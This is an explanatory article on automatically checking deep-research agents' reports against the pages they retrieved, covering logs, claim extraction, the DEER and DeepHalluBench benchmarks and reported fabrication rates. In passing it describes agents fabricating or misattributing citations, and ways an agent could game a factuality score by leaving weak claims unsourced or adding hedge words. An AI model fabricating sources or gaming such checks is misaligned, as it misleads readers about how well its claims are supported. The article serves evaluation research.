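# Checking a research agent's report against the pages it retrieved

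## What a research agent's log records and what it can be checked for

A research agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer a question by running many web searches, reading pages and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer them, usually as "deep research", and there are open-source versions. The model produces citations the same way it produces the sentences they follow, so there is no guarantee that a linked page supports the sentence. Checking by hand is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators go through 20 complete runs. Each run contained on average about 286 factual statements and 155 actions, including those in the agent's intermediate notes as well as the report, and one pass over all 20 took 25 to 50 person-hours.

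A program can do much of this work if the run's log was kept. The log, also called the trajectory, is the ordered record of searches, tool results, page contents, notes and drafts. How much the program can establish depends on what the log contains and on the question being asked about a sentence.

### From a question to a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (the line or two of text shown under a result). A fetch returns the content of the page at one address. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes the report from the text it has gathered.

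Real systems do more than retrieve pages and write a report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model in which the agent can plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize, and every action adds its output to a running research state. Searching and reading add text from outside, while the other three actions add text the model wrote. The agent then generates the report from the final state, which may hold a four-line note in place of a long PDF. An error in that note can reach the report even if the PDF was correct.

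Many systems also divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the three open-source systems that led the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses retrieved pages into summaries or excerpts, a researcher writes notes from these, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report. The paper compares this arrangement to a game of telephone, in which a message can change each time it is passed on. AI-Q adds a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts one chapter at a time. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator works from the researchers' final responses and from digests of single pages, and never runs a search itself.

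### What the log holds and what it lacks

A full log of such a run would contain the user's question, the system's instructions, every query, the result lists with their snippets, the fetched pages, the summaries and notes, the messages between agents, each draft, the final report, and any errors and retries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, gives a similar list and also distinguishes how the links between the items are established. The software around the model can record directly that a fetch returned a certain page, but not that the page supports a claim. Someone has to judge that afterwards, or the agent asserts it by attaching a citation. The survey ranks such self-reports as the weakest kind of link.

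Actual logs record much less than the full list. Hirsch and colleagues had to add code to AI-Q to write out each tool call, tool result and model output as a numbered event with the responsible agent's name. They produced similar event streams for the other two systems, then wrote a separate adapter for each one to work out which text had reached which agent.

MS-Agent's summarizer receives at most 50,000 characters of a page and TrajectoryKit's at most 200,000. If the log keeps the whole page, a checker may find support in a part that the model never received. If it keeps only the shortened text, the checker can't tell whether the rest of the page retracts a statement in that text. Sometimes the log doesn't contain the page at all. TrajectoryKit's search tool returned only titles, addresses and snippets, and Hirsch and colleagues left the snippets out of their evaluation because they had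 nothing to compare them with.

A log can also mix page text with text that a tool wrote, which can be mistaken for evidence. For every query, AI-Q's search service returns excerpts from the top three results and an answer it composed from them, both as tool results. A checker that accepts every tool result as evidence will accept the composed answer, including any errors in it. A tool may also omit facts that its underlying records contain.

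The log also has to record when a page fails to open, because the agent can still cite that page based on its search snippet. Yu and colleagues logged an agent running on the model MiroThinker-30B through 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, and found that 392 of 4,666 steps ran into blocks against automated access. On a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp, 437 of 6,170 steps did. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) calls for records that distinguish missing data from an empty result. In his own experiments, his software rewrote the logs of cases in which repeated runs had reached different decisions, replacing the tool outputs with empty lists. He could still compare which tools the agents had called, but he could no longer check whether any statement was supported.

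Outsiders usually have no log for commercial products. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed the runs of five of them from what the web interfaces displayed, using parsers and language models, and checked the results by hand against the displayed pages. They treat these reconstructions as proxies for the real process. They could not score Grok's planning because its interface showed no planning steps. Academic systems often lack public records of their runs too. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 "AI scientist" systems, which automate parts of scientific work such as running experiments and drafting papers. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

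### Three questions about one sentence

Even if the log is good, a reader might want to know three different things about a sentence in the report. An invented example shows how they differ.

A report on tidal power contains the sentence "The Harwick barrage generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023", with a link to the operator's website. According to the log, the agent did fetch the operator's page, which gives the barrage's capacity and opening date and no output figures. Ten steps earlier the agent had fetched a trade magazine article from February 2024 that puts Harwick's output for the previous year at 412 gigawatt-hours. The magazine had swapped two digits. The meter readings, which the agent never found, come to 142. (The barrage, the magazine and the figures are all made up.)

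Does the cited page support the sentence? No. Does anything the agent retrieved support it? Yes, the magazine article. Is it true? No.

Each question requires checking the claim against a different set of texts, called the evidence scope. The cited page is enough to answer the first question, while the second requires everything the agent retrieved. The log isn't enough to answer the third, because it doesn't contain the meter readings. Zhan and colleagues call a claim like this one a misattribution, because its cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. They call a claim a fabrication if nothing in the recorded run supports it. Each type made up between 7% and 22% of claims across six systems on a deliberately difficult set of questions.

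"Supported" means only that a claim follows from the texts in the evidence scope, which matters when an editor repairs a sentence. If the editor moves the citation from the operator's page to the magazine, the sentence passes every check that the log allows but is still false. If neither page had mentioned output and the model had produced the figure 142 from its training data, the sentence would be true but would still count as a fabrication.

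A cited page can support a claim even when the log doesn't show that the agent received the supporting material. Hirsch and colleagues describe an AI-Q report that cited a study of Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety. Two parts of the sentence citing the study had no support in anything the orchestrator had received. The cited web page discusses some of those points, so a reader who followed the link would find part of the sentence confirmed. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject.

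### The usual procedure

Most checking systems work in the same order, although they make different choices at nearly every step.

The checker first extracts claims from the report, each a single checkable factual statement. "Harwick generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023, twice its output in 2020" contains two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong. The checker discards sentences that only introduce or connect other material. Hirsch and colleagues instead use whole sentences as the unit, because research systems typically attach citations sentence by sentence.

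The methods also differ in which evidence they use. Zhan and colleagues compare a claim in the final report with the documents it cites, and a claim in the agent's intermediate notes with everything retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues, who want to know which agent made a mistake, compare each agent's output with the text that agent received. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public search engines and research agents, tests every statement against every source the system listed. The results go in a grid with one row per statement and one column per source, and a second grid of the same shape records which sources each statement cites. Comparing the two grids shows which citations support their statements, which don't, and which uncited sources would have supported a statement.

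A typical run retrieves hundreds of documents, too many to reread for each claim, so the checker has to select candidate passages. Zhan and colleagues split the documents into 15-sentence passages, rank them by how close they are in meaning to the claim, and keep the top five. If the right passage isn't among those five, the claim will probably fail the check even if the next step works well. They say they can't directly measure how often this happens in real runs, because nobody has marked the correct passages in them.

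The next step is the entailment test, which assesses whether the text implies the claim. This is done by either a classifier trained for the purpose or a language model given instructions, which is called a judge. The wording of the instructions matters. Hirsch and colleagues adapted a prompt in which the top grade, "fully supported", requires only that most of the information come from the documents. Zhan and colleagues told their judge to favour support in ambiguous cases, and note that this may make their error estimates conservative. Judges also disagree with people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had annotators label 100 statement-source pairs and found a correlation of 0.62 with the judge, which they call moderate. They then used the judge about 80,000 times because human labelling on that scale would have cost too much.

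Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into a score. Some systems also use the verdicts to revise the report by removing, correcting or qualifying the claims that failed.

### The support score

The basic score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims. Khatchadourian writes it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{g(c, E) = \text{supported}\}$$

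where *C* is the set of checkable claims in an output, *E* is the evidence that the log retained, and *g* is the rule that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. The term in the sum is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A report with 20 checkable claims, 14 of them supported, scores 0.70.

Khatchadourian presents this as a target, not a working grader, because nearly all the difficulty is in *g* and *C*. Numbers need a tolerance. If a page gives 411.6 and the report gives 412, hardly anyone would object, but "about 400" is less clear, and the formula doesn't specify whether to accept it. Matching figures isn't enough either. In his example, a report states that an account exceeded a limit. A text may contain the right account and both numbers without establishing that the balance was above the limit at the relevant time.

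Some claims need several passages. In the same example, the balance may be in one document and the limit in another. Zhan and colleagues count a claim as supported if at least one document supports it, so a claim that needs two documents is marked unsupported. Hirsch and colleagues collect all the relevant passages and test the claim against them together, which handles such claims better.

Unresolved claims can change the score a lot. Suppose the judge finds support for 14 of the 20 claims, rejects 3 and can't decide on 3 because the pages wouldn't load. The score is 0.70 if the undecided claims are included in the denominator and 0.82 if they are excluded. Comparing two systems by their published scores is risky when the publications don't state which method they used. If a report has no checkable claims, the score is zero divided by zero. Khatchadourian advises reporting that there were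 no checkable claims, or that the evidence is missing, instead of giving a perfect score.

### Logged copies and fresh copies

Pages that won't load are mainly a problem for checkers that have no log and must fetch the cited addresses again. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did so and got errors for roughly 15% of addresses, because of paywalls or missing pages. They excluded those sources from calculations that needed full text, noting that a user probably couldn't open them either. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by search-assisted language models, the crawler retrieved only 231,105 of 396,670 addresses (58.3%). Most failures came from blocked bots, pages that depend on JavaScript, and formats such as PDF. Forums failed most often and news sites least, so news is overrepresented among the retrieved pages. An agent that relies heavily on forums would be scored on an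 unrepresentative part of its sources.

Some failures come from the checking software. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes an evaluation program that mistook a journal reference for a web address and tried to download it. The program also ran into timeouts and rate limits. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an automatic link checker classified some addresses as "unknown", and an audit with a browser found that 89% of them were either live or blocked but accessible. Reddit links failed when checked in batches but worked when checked one at a time, so the researchers counted them all as live, accepting that a few might be invented.

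A link can also fail because the agent invented the address. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that 1 of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed, against 19.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, a gap that is hard to explain by paywalls alone. A checker that treats every failure the same way will either miss invented addresses or flag real ones as invented. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the checker marked 2.74% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable", and its written reasoning mentioned refused access in 23.9% of those cases. The true share may be higher, because a blocked checker doesn't always mention the block.

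A page that still loads may have changed since the run. If the operator in the invented example adds the correct output for 2023 to its website a month after the run, a fresh copy of the page will contradict the report, while the logged copy gives no figure for that year. The logged copy is the right one for checking what information the agent had. The fresh copy is also useful because it shows what a reader who clicks the link today will find.

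*LongSearchEval* (2026) combines the two. Its checker reuses the stored text of a cited page and downloads the page again only if the stored copy looks abnormal. A claim gets a separate label if every address it cites failed only because of access problems, such as a timeout or a bot block. The label doesn't apply if an address is fabricated or if a page is reachable but doesn't support the claim.

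Fetching the pages again has one advantage over even a complete log, because it doesn't depend on whoever kept the log. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging systems and found no mention of signing or other protection against later alteration. When the company that runs the agent also supplies the log, an outside checker has to trust the stored pages or compare at least some of them with the live web.

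## Splitting a report into checkable claims: the DEER benchmark

A checker needs a list of claims to compare with a page, whichever copy of the page it uses. According to *DeepFact* (2026), a report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and many make sense only alongside other parts of the report. The checker has to separate these statements without changing their meaning.

### Why reports are hard to split

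Pronouns and similar expressions cause the most obvious trouble. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "They will update the policy next year". Nobody can check it without knowing who "they" are, which policy the writer means and when the text was written. A bullet point such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a description of what a company did, and often only the line above the list settles it. Sometimes the context doesn't help. A sentence crediting AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies could mean both advances at both companies, or one at each.

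Qualifications can be pages away from the claims they apply to. If a report mentions in its introduction that all prices exclude tax, a price in its sixth section is easy to misjudge in isolation. The extraction prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) therefore requires the model to tag each claim with the identifiers of the passages that state its conditions, even if it also extracts those conditions as separate claims.

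Many sentences also mix fact with opinion. Another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". A checker can verify the two numbers but not "iconic".

Writers often let one citation cover a whole paragraph. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each cited claim with each of its sources, and scores the pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Perplexity's reports averaged about 25 such pairs and Qwen's about 117. Claims without a citation don't affect the score. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) criticises citation checks for missing these claims, and uses an agent that looks for evidence itself. The DEER benchmark instead tries to work out which of the report's citations an uncited claim relies on.

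### How DEER extracts and classifies claims

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subject areas. A language model grades each report on 101 points of structure, reasoning and style, and a separate module extracts and verifies the claims. The module is needed because, in the reports analysed, only 62.5% of the claims with a traceable source had a citation in the same sentence.

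The module numbers every sentence by paragraph and position, then processes 20 sentences at a time. Each request to the model contains the whole report, followed by the 20 target sentences and an instruction to extract claims only from those. Including the whole report lets the model use context to resolve pronouns. The small batches are meant to counter language models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long text. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise reports, uses a similar arrangement but highlights one section at a time.

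The model splits sentences that contain several claims and assigns each claim to one of six types, A to F. The type depends on whether the claim needs outside evidence and, if so, where in the report its source appears. The invented tidal power report can illustrate this. Suppose an early section gives the Harwick barrage's capacity as 90 megawatts and cites source [2]. A later section contains this paragraph:

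> Silt has made the Harwick basin 1.2 metres shallower since 2005 [4]. Removing it costs the operator £3 million a year, which is too much for a plant with a capacity of 90 megawatts. Two of the turbines will need replacing by 2030. The next section turns to wildlife.

A correct extraction would produce six claims:

| Claim | Type | Checked against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silt has made the Harwick basin 1.2 metres shallower since 2005. | A: citation in the same sentence | [4] |
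| Removing silt from the Harwick basin costs the operator £3 million a year. | B: citation elsewhere in the same section | [4] |
| The Harwick barrage has a capacity of 90 megawatts. | C: citation in an earlier section | [2] |
| The next section covers wildlife. | D: describes or recaps the report | nothing |
| £3 million a year is too much for a plant of Harwick's capacity. | E: opinion, common knowledge or other claim that needs no citation | nothing |
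| Two of Harwick's turbines will need replacing by 2030. | F: needs evidence, but the report gives no source | nothing |

DEER verifies only types A to C. The dredging cost could be type F, since the writer may have found the £3 million somewhere other than source [4]. The prompt instructs the model not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim unless it clearly does, but the model still has to guess what the writer intended.

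The prompt isn't always consistent about opinions. Its definitions put subjective claims in type E, but in one of its examples, "This is crucial" follows a cited sentence about urban green spaces, and the model answer lists it as a type B claim. The listed claim doesn't say what "This" refers to, so a checker would have to search the cited studies for evidence that something unspecified is crucial.

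### Recovering the missing citations

For types B and C, the model also records the number of the sentence that carries the relevant citation. DEER then copies that sentence's citations to the claim, a step that Han and colleagues call back-tracking. They define the set of citations to check for sentence $s_i$ as

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of citations printed in a sentence and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences on which, in the model's judgment, $s_i$ depends. In the example, the second sentence has no citations of its own. Its claim about dredging inherits [4] from the sentence before it, and its claim about capacity inherits [2] from the earlier section. The formula covers only earlier sentences, but the prompt accepts a citation anywhere in the same section, so it can also handle a citation placed at the end of a paragraph.

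DEER next fetches the cited pages, selects the two most relevant chunks of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and has GPT-5-mini judge whether they support the claim. Suppose page [4] confirms the loss of depth but doesn't mention dredging costs, and page [2] confirms the capacity. DEER's factuality score is the share of type A, B and C claims that are supported, here 2 out of 3. Its evidence coverage score is the share of all claims that belong to those types, here 3 out of 6.

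The unsourced claim about the turbines doesn't lower the factuality score, because the score's denominator excludes type F claims. If the model had classified the dredging cost as type F too, factuality would have risen from 0.67 to 1.00 and coverage would have fallen to 2 out of 6. An agent could improve its factuality score by giving no source for its weakest claims. Coverage would fall, but headings and recaps also lower coverage, so a reader needs the number of type F claims to interpret the drop.

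It's also unclear why the dredging claim failed. The agent may have invented the figure, DEER may have copied the wrong citation, or the agent may have read the figure on a page it didn't cite. DEER checks only the linked pages, so it can't detect the last case, but Zhan and colleagues' search through everything the agent retrieved could.

### How well the steps work

To test extraction, Han and colleagues had annotators go through two randomly selected reports sentence by sentence. The annotators extracted 728 claims, assigned the types and recorded where the evidence for types A to C was. GPT-5-mini, working in batches of 20, covered 90.7% of these claims and missed about 68. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether an extracted claim covered one of the annotators' claims. Comparing words wouldn't have worked, because two extractions can express the same fact differently. GPT-5-mini produced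 only 5.2 claims per paragraph against the annotators' 7.2, so it was probably combining facts that the annotators had separated, and GPT-5 accepted many of the combinations.

Measured against the human labels for the six types, the module's F1 was 67.5 out of 100. F1 combines precision (how many of the module's selections are right) and recall (how many of the right ones it finds). The score rose to 79 in a binary version that tests only whether a claim belongs to types A to C. The module would score 79, for example, if it missed 21 of every 100 claims it should verify and 21 of every 100 it selected were wrong. Han and colleagues conclude that it reliably identifies claims requiring external evidence, which seems generous. The binary version also treats D, E and F as one group, so confusing an unsourced fact with common knowledge doesn't count as an error. That confusion matters elsewhere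 in DEER, where types D and E count as valid information and type F doesn't.

Using a stronger model didn't fix this. GPT-5.2 found up to 96.3% of the reference claims, but its six-type F1 in that setting was 59.3, and its binary F1 was about the same as GPT-5-mini's.

The back-tracking test used 131 claims of types B and C that the model had already classified correctly, again with human labels as the reference. Precision was 0.71 and recall was 0.74. Collecting every citation within a fixed distance of the claim instead gave a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.80 with the narrowest window tested, and 0.56 and 0.93 with the widest. Back-tracking therefore selects fewer irrelevant citations but misses more of the right ones. The better method depends on the use, because a missing page can make a supported claim fail, while an extra page mostly adds text to process.

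Han and colleagues estimate that back-tracking raises the share of verifiable claims that DEER can check from 62.5% to about 91%. The estimate allows for errors in back-tracking but apparently not for errors in classification, so the real figure is probably lower.

The final support verdict was hardest to test because there were so few unsupported claims. Two people examined 100 claims and marked 82 as supported and 5 as not supported. A checker that always answered "supported" would have been right on 94% of those 87, while DEER's chosen setting was right on 77%. Han and colleagues therefore made a second test set by negating supported claims or changing their numbers, and accuracy on that set was 88.5%. Altered numbers may be easier to notice than the subtle overstatements in real reports.

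### The same report with different units

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Harwick opened in 1998, has a capacity of 90 megawatts and generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023". The operator's page confirms the opening date and capacity, but the output figure is false. A checker that scores whole sentences gives the sentence 0 out of 1, while one that scores atomic claims, which can't usefully be split further, gives it 2 out of 3.

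The gap between the two scores depends on how the errors are distributed. If a report has 30 sentences with three facts each, and ten of the 90 facts are false, the atomic score is 80 out of 90, or 0.89, wherever the errors are. The sentence score is 20 out of 30, or 0.67, if the errors fall in ten different sentences, but 26 out of 30, or 0.87, if they fall in only four. Both units are valid, but their scores aren't comparable, because the sentence score measures how often a reader can rely on a complete sentence and the atomic score measures how much of the information is right.

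There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting a sentence into atomic claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which clearly contains two claims. But one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". If New York had no such ban, the sentence would score 1 out of 2 when split into two claims. Adding the claim about at least one state and the existence of both states would raise the score to 4 out of 5 without any change to the text. People and programs also split the same sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them.

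As a compromise, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) checks a statement as a whole, as a core fact with attached qualifiers, but scores the fact and each qualifier separately. Its example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the checker treats this as one claim, a wrong year reduces the score to zero. If it extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a page that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict it. TriQua counts the core fact and two qualifiers as three units, so a wrong year gives 2 out of 3.

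On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average. Scoring each claim as a whole increased the difference to between 0.09 and 0.10. But the human score was a proportion of atomic facts, so the test favours small units.

Splitting doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues gave a model short claims with the relevant evidence, it reached an F1 of 86.2 checking each claim whole, 85.9 using TriQua, and 81.1 to 83.6 using two other splitting methods. One reason is that a single wrongly rejected part makes the whole claim fail. *MiniCheck* (2024) applied the same all-or-nothing rule and found no consistent gain from splitting, at two to four times the cost. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps only when each part comes with its own matching evidence.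 Research reports may benefit more than short claims, because different parts of a sentence often rely on different pages, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What gets lost

Splitting a sentence too finely can remove the part that most needs checking. "Output fell because silt blocked two turbines" becomes "Output fell" and "Silt blocked two turbines". Sources may support both claims even if none links the silt to the fall in output. "The basin will last until 2060 if the operator dredges every year" loses its condition and becomes a prediction that nobody made. "Harwick's output fell less than that of its neighbours" may lose its comparison and become "Harwick's output fell".

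*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the model list such relations, including causes, conditions, comparisons, negations and attributions, before it splits anything. Zhan and colleagues use a simpler prompt that lets the model split only between truly parallel facts and tells it to keep a complex sentence whole if splitting would damage its meaning.

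Metropolitansky and Larson measured how much lost context matters. They compared four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. For each extracted claim, they had a model write a fuller version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims. In another 8% to 10%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the fuller one. In their example, a sentence describes a man named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy. An extractor that keeps only "Miller has been described as an architect" may find support on a page about someone who designs buildings.

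Extractors also leave facts out. In the same study, a model divided each sentence into pieces of information and marked which ones were verifiable. The results cover only sentences where the model's labels agreed with human annotators on whether there was anything to verify, and 80 sentences were reviewed by hand. The extractor VeriScore covered 56% of the verifiable pieces, Claimify 88%, and DnD 92%. But DnD also included about 80% of the unverifiable pieces, and 11% of its claims didn't follow from the original text, so a report could fail a check because of a statement the extractor introduced. *Peerify* (2026), which extracted claims from peer reviews, found recall between 54% and 76% for three extractors, with a model again judging the matches.

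Losses were smaller for *VetScore* (2026), a checker for long answers to veterinary questions. The paper reports no omissions in 120 manually reviewed extractions but other problems in 11, most of them minor. Five of the 11 slightly changed the original meaning. Correcting all 11 changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

A claim the extractor misses is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the support score. If 80 of a report's 100 claims have support and the extractor misses 20, the score is 1.00 if all 20 were unsupported and 0.75 if all were supported. When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear facts, but labels it "Cannot be disambiguated". If a checker shows those labels, readers can at least see which sentences it didn't check.

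## Searching everything the agent retrieved: DeepHalluBench

DEER reads only the pages a report cites. A checker with the log can search everything the agent retrieved, and the simplest way to do this is to ignore the citations.

### One pass over the tool responses

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare search agents on 300 questions from BrowseComp. Each agent ran on OpenAI's model o3 and gave a short answer with an explanation. A judge, also o3, split the explanation into at most ten atomic claims, then listed the claims that each tool response supported. The judge was told to count a claim as supported if at least one response "mostly" supported it without contradicting it. The score is the share of claims that no response supported, averaged over runs.

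Yen and colleagues calculated this share only for runs in which the agent gave a wrong answer, so it excludes runs in which the agent declined to answer.

| System | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong answer (remainder) | Unsupported claims in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.0% | 56.7% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 4.3% | 47.4% | 46.8% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 32.3% | 47.7% | 96.2% |
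| SLIM | 56.0% | 27.7% | 16.3% | 19.0% |

SLIM, which Yen and colleagues developed, has by far the lowest share of unsupported claims. But each system was scored only on questions it got wrong, so SLIM's figure comes from about 49 runs and ReAct's from about 276, on different sets of questions. Scores over all the runs would have been easier to compare.

Part of ReAct's high figure comes from how it handles search results. It adds the full text of every result to the model's input until the input overflows, and the software then has the model answer without any tools. With the ten-turn limit used here, this happened on most questions, so the model wrote many of its explanations without the pages that the judge later searched. Hugging Face's system used no tools in about 10% of its runs, and every claim in such a run fails automatically, but that accounts for only a small part of its 96.2%.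 Yen and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on what the model learned in training when their searches fail.

They had to leave a fifth system, GPT-Researcher, out of this comparison because its software doesn't return the contents of its search results.

Ten claims may be enough for a short explanation, but a long report can contain hundreds, and having a language model reread every tool response for each one would take a lot of compute. The method also doesn't check citations, so a claim with a wrong link passes if another page supports it.

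### Two rounds

DeepHalluBench, a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, combines a citation check with a search of the whole log. It covers several kinds of error, including bad search plans and overlooked evidence, and the paper classifies them under a scheme called PING (PIES in an earlier version). In this scheme, unsupported claims are grounding errors.

In the first round, the checker compares each claim in the final report with the documents the report cites for it. If a cited document supports the claim, the checker accepts the claim and stores it with the supporting passages for later use. Otherwise, the claim goes to a second round, in which the checker searches every document the agent retrieved. It classifies the claim as a misattribution if any of those documents supports it and as a fabrication if none does.

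For example, the invented sentence about the Harwick barrage would fail the first-round check against the operator's page, but the trade magazine would support it in the second round.

A misattributed claim may only need a different link, while a fabricated one needs a new search or has to be removed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, also separates the two because their causes and remedies differ. In that study, a number is fabricated if no experiment produced it, and misattributed if an experiment did produce it but the paper reports it for a different experiment, metric or run. That kind of misattribution makes the sentence itself wrong, whereas a misattributed sentence in DeepHalluBench may be correct and only have the wrong link.

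Claims in the agent's intermediate notes usually have no citations, so the checker starts by comparing them with the full retrieval history. The notes also contain remarks that wouldn't appear on any web page but aren't fabrications in any useful sense. For example, after reading the operator's site, an agent might write "The operator doesn't publish output figures, so the trade press is the best place to look".

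If a note fails the first round, the checker retrieves the ten most similar claims from its store of supported claims, and a language model decides whether the note follows from them and from the agent's actions. In one example in the prompt, the model should accept that a blog post's title reveals a poet's research direction, because an earlier supported claim gave the title. In another, the model must reject the claim that a blogger organized a summer workshop, because earlier searches found no evidence that she had hosted events.

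The prompt also lets the model accept common knowledge that none of the stored claims mention. This is reasonable for working notes, but a fact from the model's training data might then pass in a note and fail in the report. Also, if the checker wrongly accepts a claim early in a run, it can later use that stored claim as a reason to accept others.

### Finding the right passage

Zhan and colleagues narrow the search in two steps. Having a language model read all the retrieved documents for every claim would be slow, and irrelevant text can distract the model.

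An embedding model first converts the claim and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker discards any passage whose similarity to the claim is below 0.4. A second model, the reranker, then scores the remaining passages for relevance, and the five highest-scoring passages go on to the entailment test.

Zhan and colleagues chose the settings using FEVER, a collection of short claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. They tried passages of 1 to 20 sentences. Passages of fewer than five sentences often cut off necessary context. Results levelled off around 13 sentences, peaked at 15 and dipped slightly beyond that. With the similarity threshold at 0.4, the checker was right on 95.2% of claims, compared with 94.3% at 0.3 and only 80.3% at 0.7. A high threshold removes passages that state the fact in different words, so a supported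 claim can fail without any model comparing it with the right text.

The best settings for FEVER may not be the best for research reports. A Wikipedia article usually names its subject near the relevant fact. A 90-page PDF might name the Harwick barrage in a chapter title and give its output in a table 12 pages later, labelled only by a column heading. The passage containing the table could then look unrelated to the claim.

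### The classifier and the judge

The entailment test also has two stages. A small classifier estimates whether a passage implies the claim. If it predicts that it does with a confidence above 0.99, the checker accepts the claim. All other cases go to a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which judges them.

The threshold is so strict because the classifier is less accurate when its confidence is lower. On a subset of 659 FEVER claims, it was right on 98.5% of the 261 claims where its confidence was above 0.99. Its accuracy was 86% for confidence between 0.95 and 0.99, and 68% between 0.90 and 0.95, though only 25 claims fell in that last range.

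The two-stage test was right on 94.0% of the 659 claims, and the judge alone on 93.3%, a difference of four or five claims. On 279 scientific claims from the SciFact-Open collection, the difference was one claim. The reason to use the classifier is therefore that it reduces the number of claims the judge has to check by about 40%, with no visible loss of accuracy.

It may still miss errors on technical subjects. On SciFact-Open, about 10% of its most confident verdicts were wrong. If it wrongly accepts a claim with that much confidence, the claim never reaches the judge, and the second round, which covers only failures, doesn't recheck it.

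The judge's instructions are also lenient. They require it to accept reasonable inferences. In one example, a trial result above 90% supports the claim that a vaccine was "highly effective", though a reader might want to know what the trial measured before agreeing. When a claim is about the agent's own actions, such as opening a product page, text from that page is enough to support it.

### The grounding score

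The grounding score is the share of claims that end up with either label:

$$H = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

Lower is better, unlike the support score. Suppose the Harwick run produces 20 claims, 12 in the final report and 8 in the agent's notes, with these results:

| Result | Report | Notes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported in the first round | 8 | 5 | 13 |
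| Accepted as a reflection | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Misattribution | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fabrication | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All claims | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The score is (3 + 2) / 20, or 0.25. For the report alone it would be 4 out of 12, or 0.33, because this agent's notes are more accurate than its report. Ten additional accurate notes would lower the combined score to 5 out of 30, or 0.17, without any change to the report, so a reader deciding how far to trust the report needs the report-only score.

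Hedged statements don't enter the calculation, because the extraction prompt discards anything speculative, including sentences with "may", "likely" or "seems". "Harwick generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023" counts as a claim, but "Harwick likely generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023" doesn't, so an agent could avoid a fabrication label by adding one word. Hedged sentences are harder to check, because the sources might support the figure, the uncertainty, both or neither, but a precise figure still needs a source.

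### Results for six systems

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Zhan and colleagues reported these combined rates of fabrication and misattribution:

| System | Fabricated or misattributed claims |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini | 21.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% |
| Qwen | 23.1% |
| Grok | 27.4% |
| Salesforce | 32.3% |

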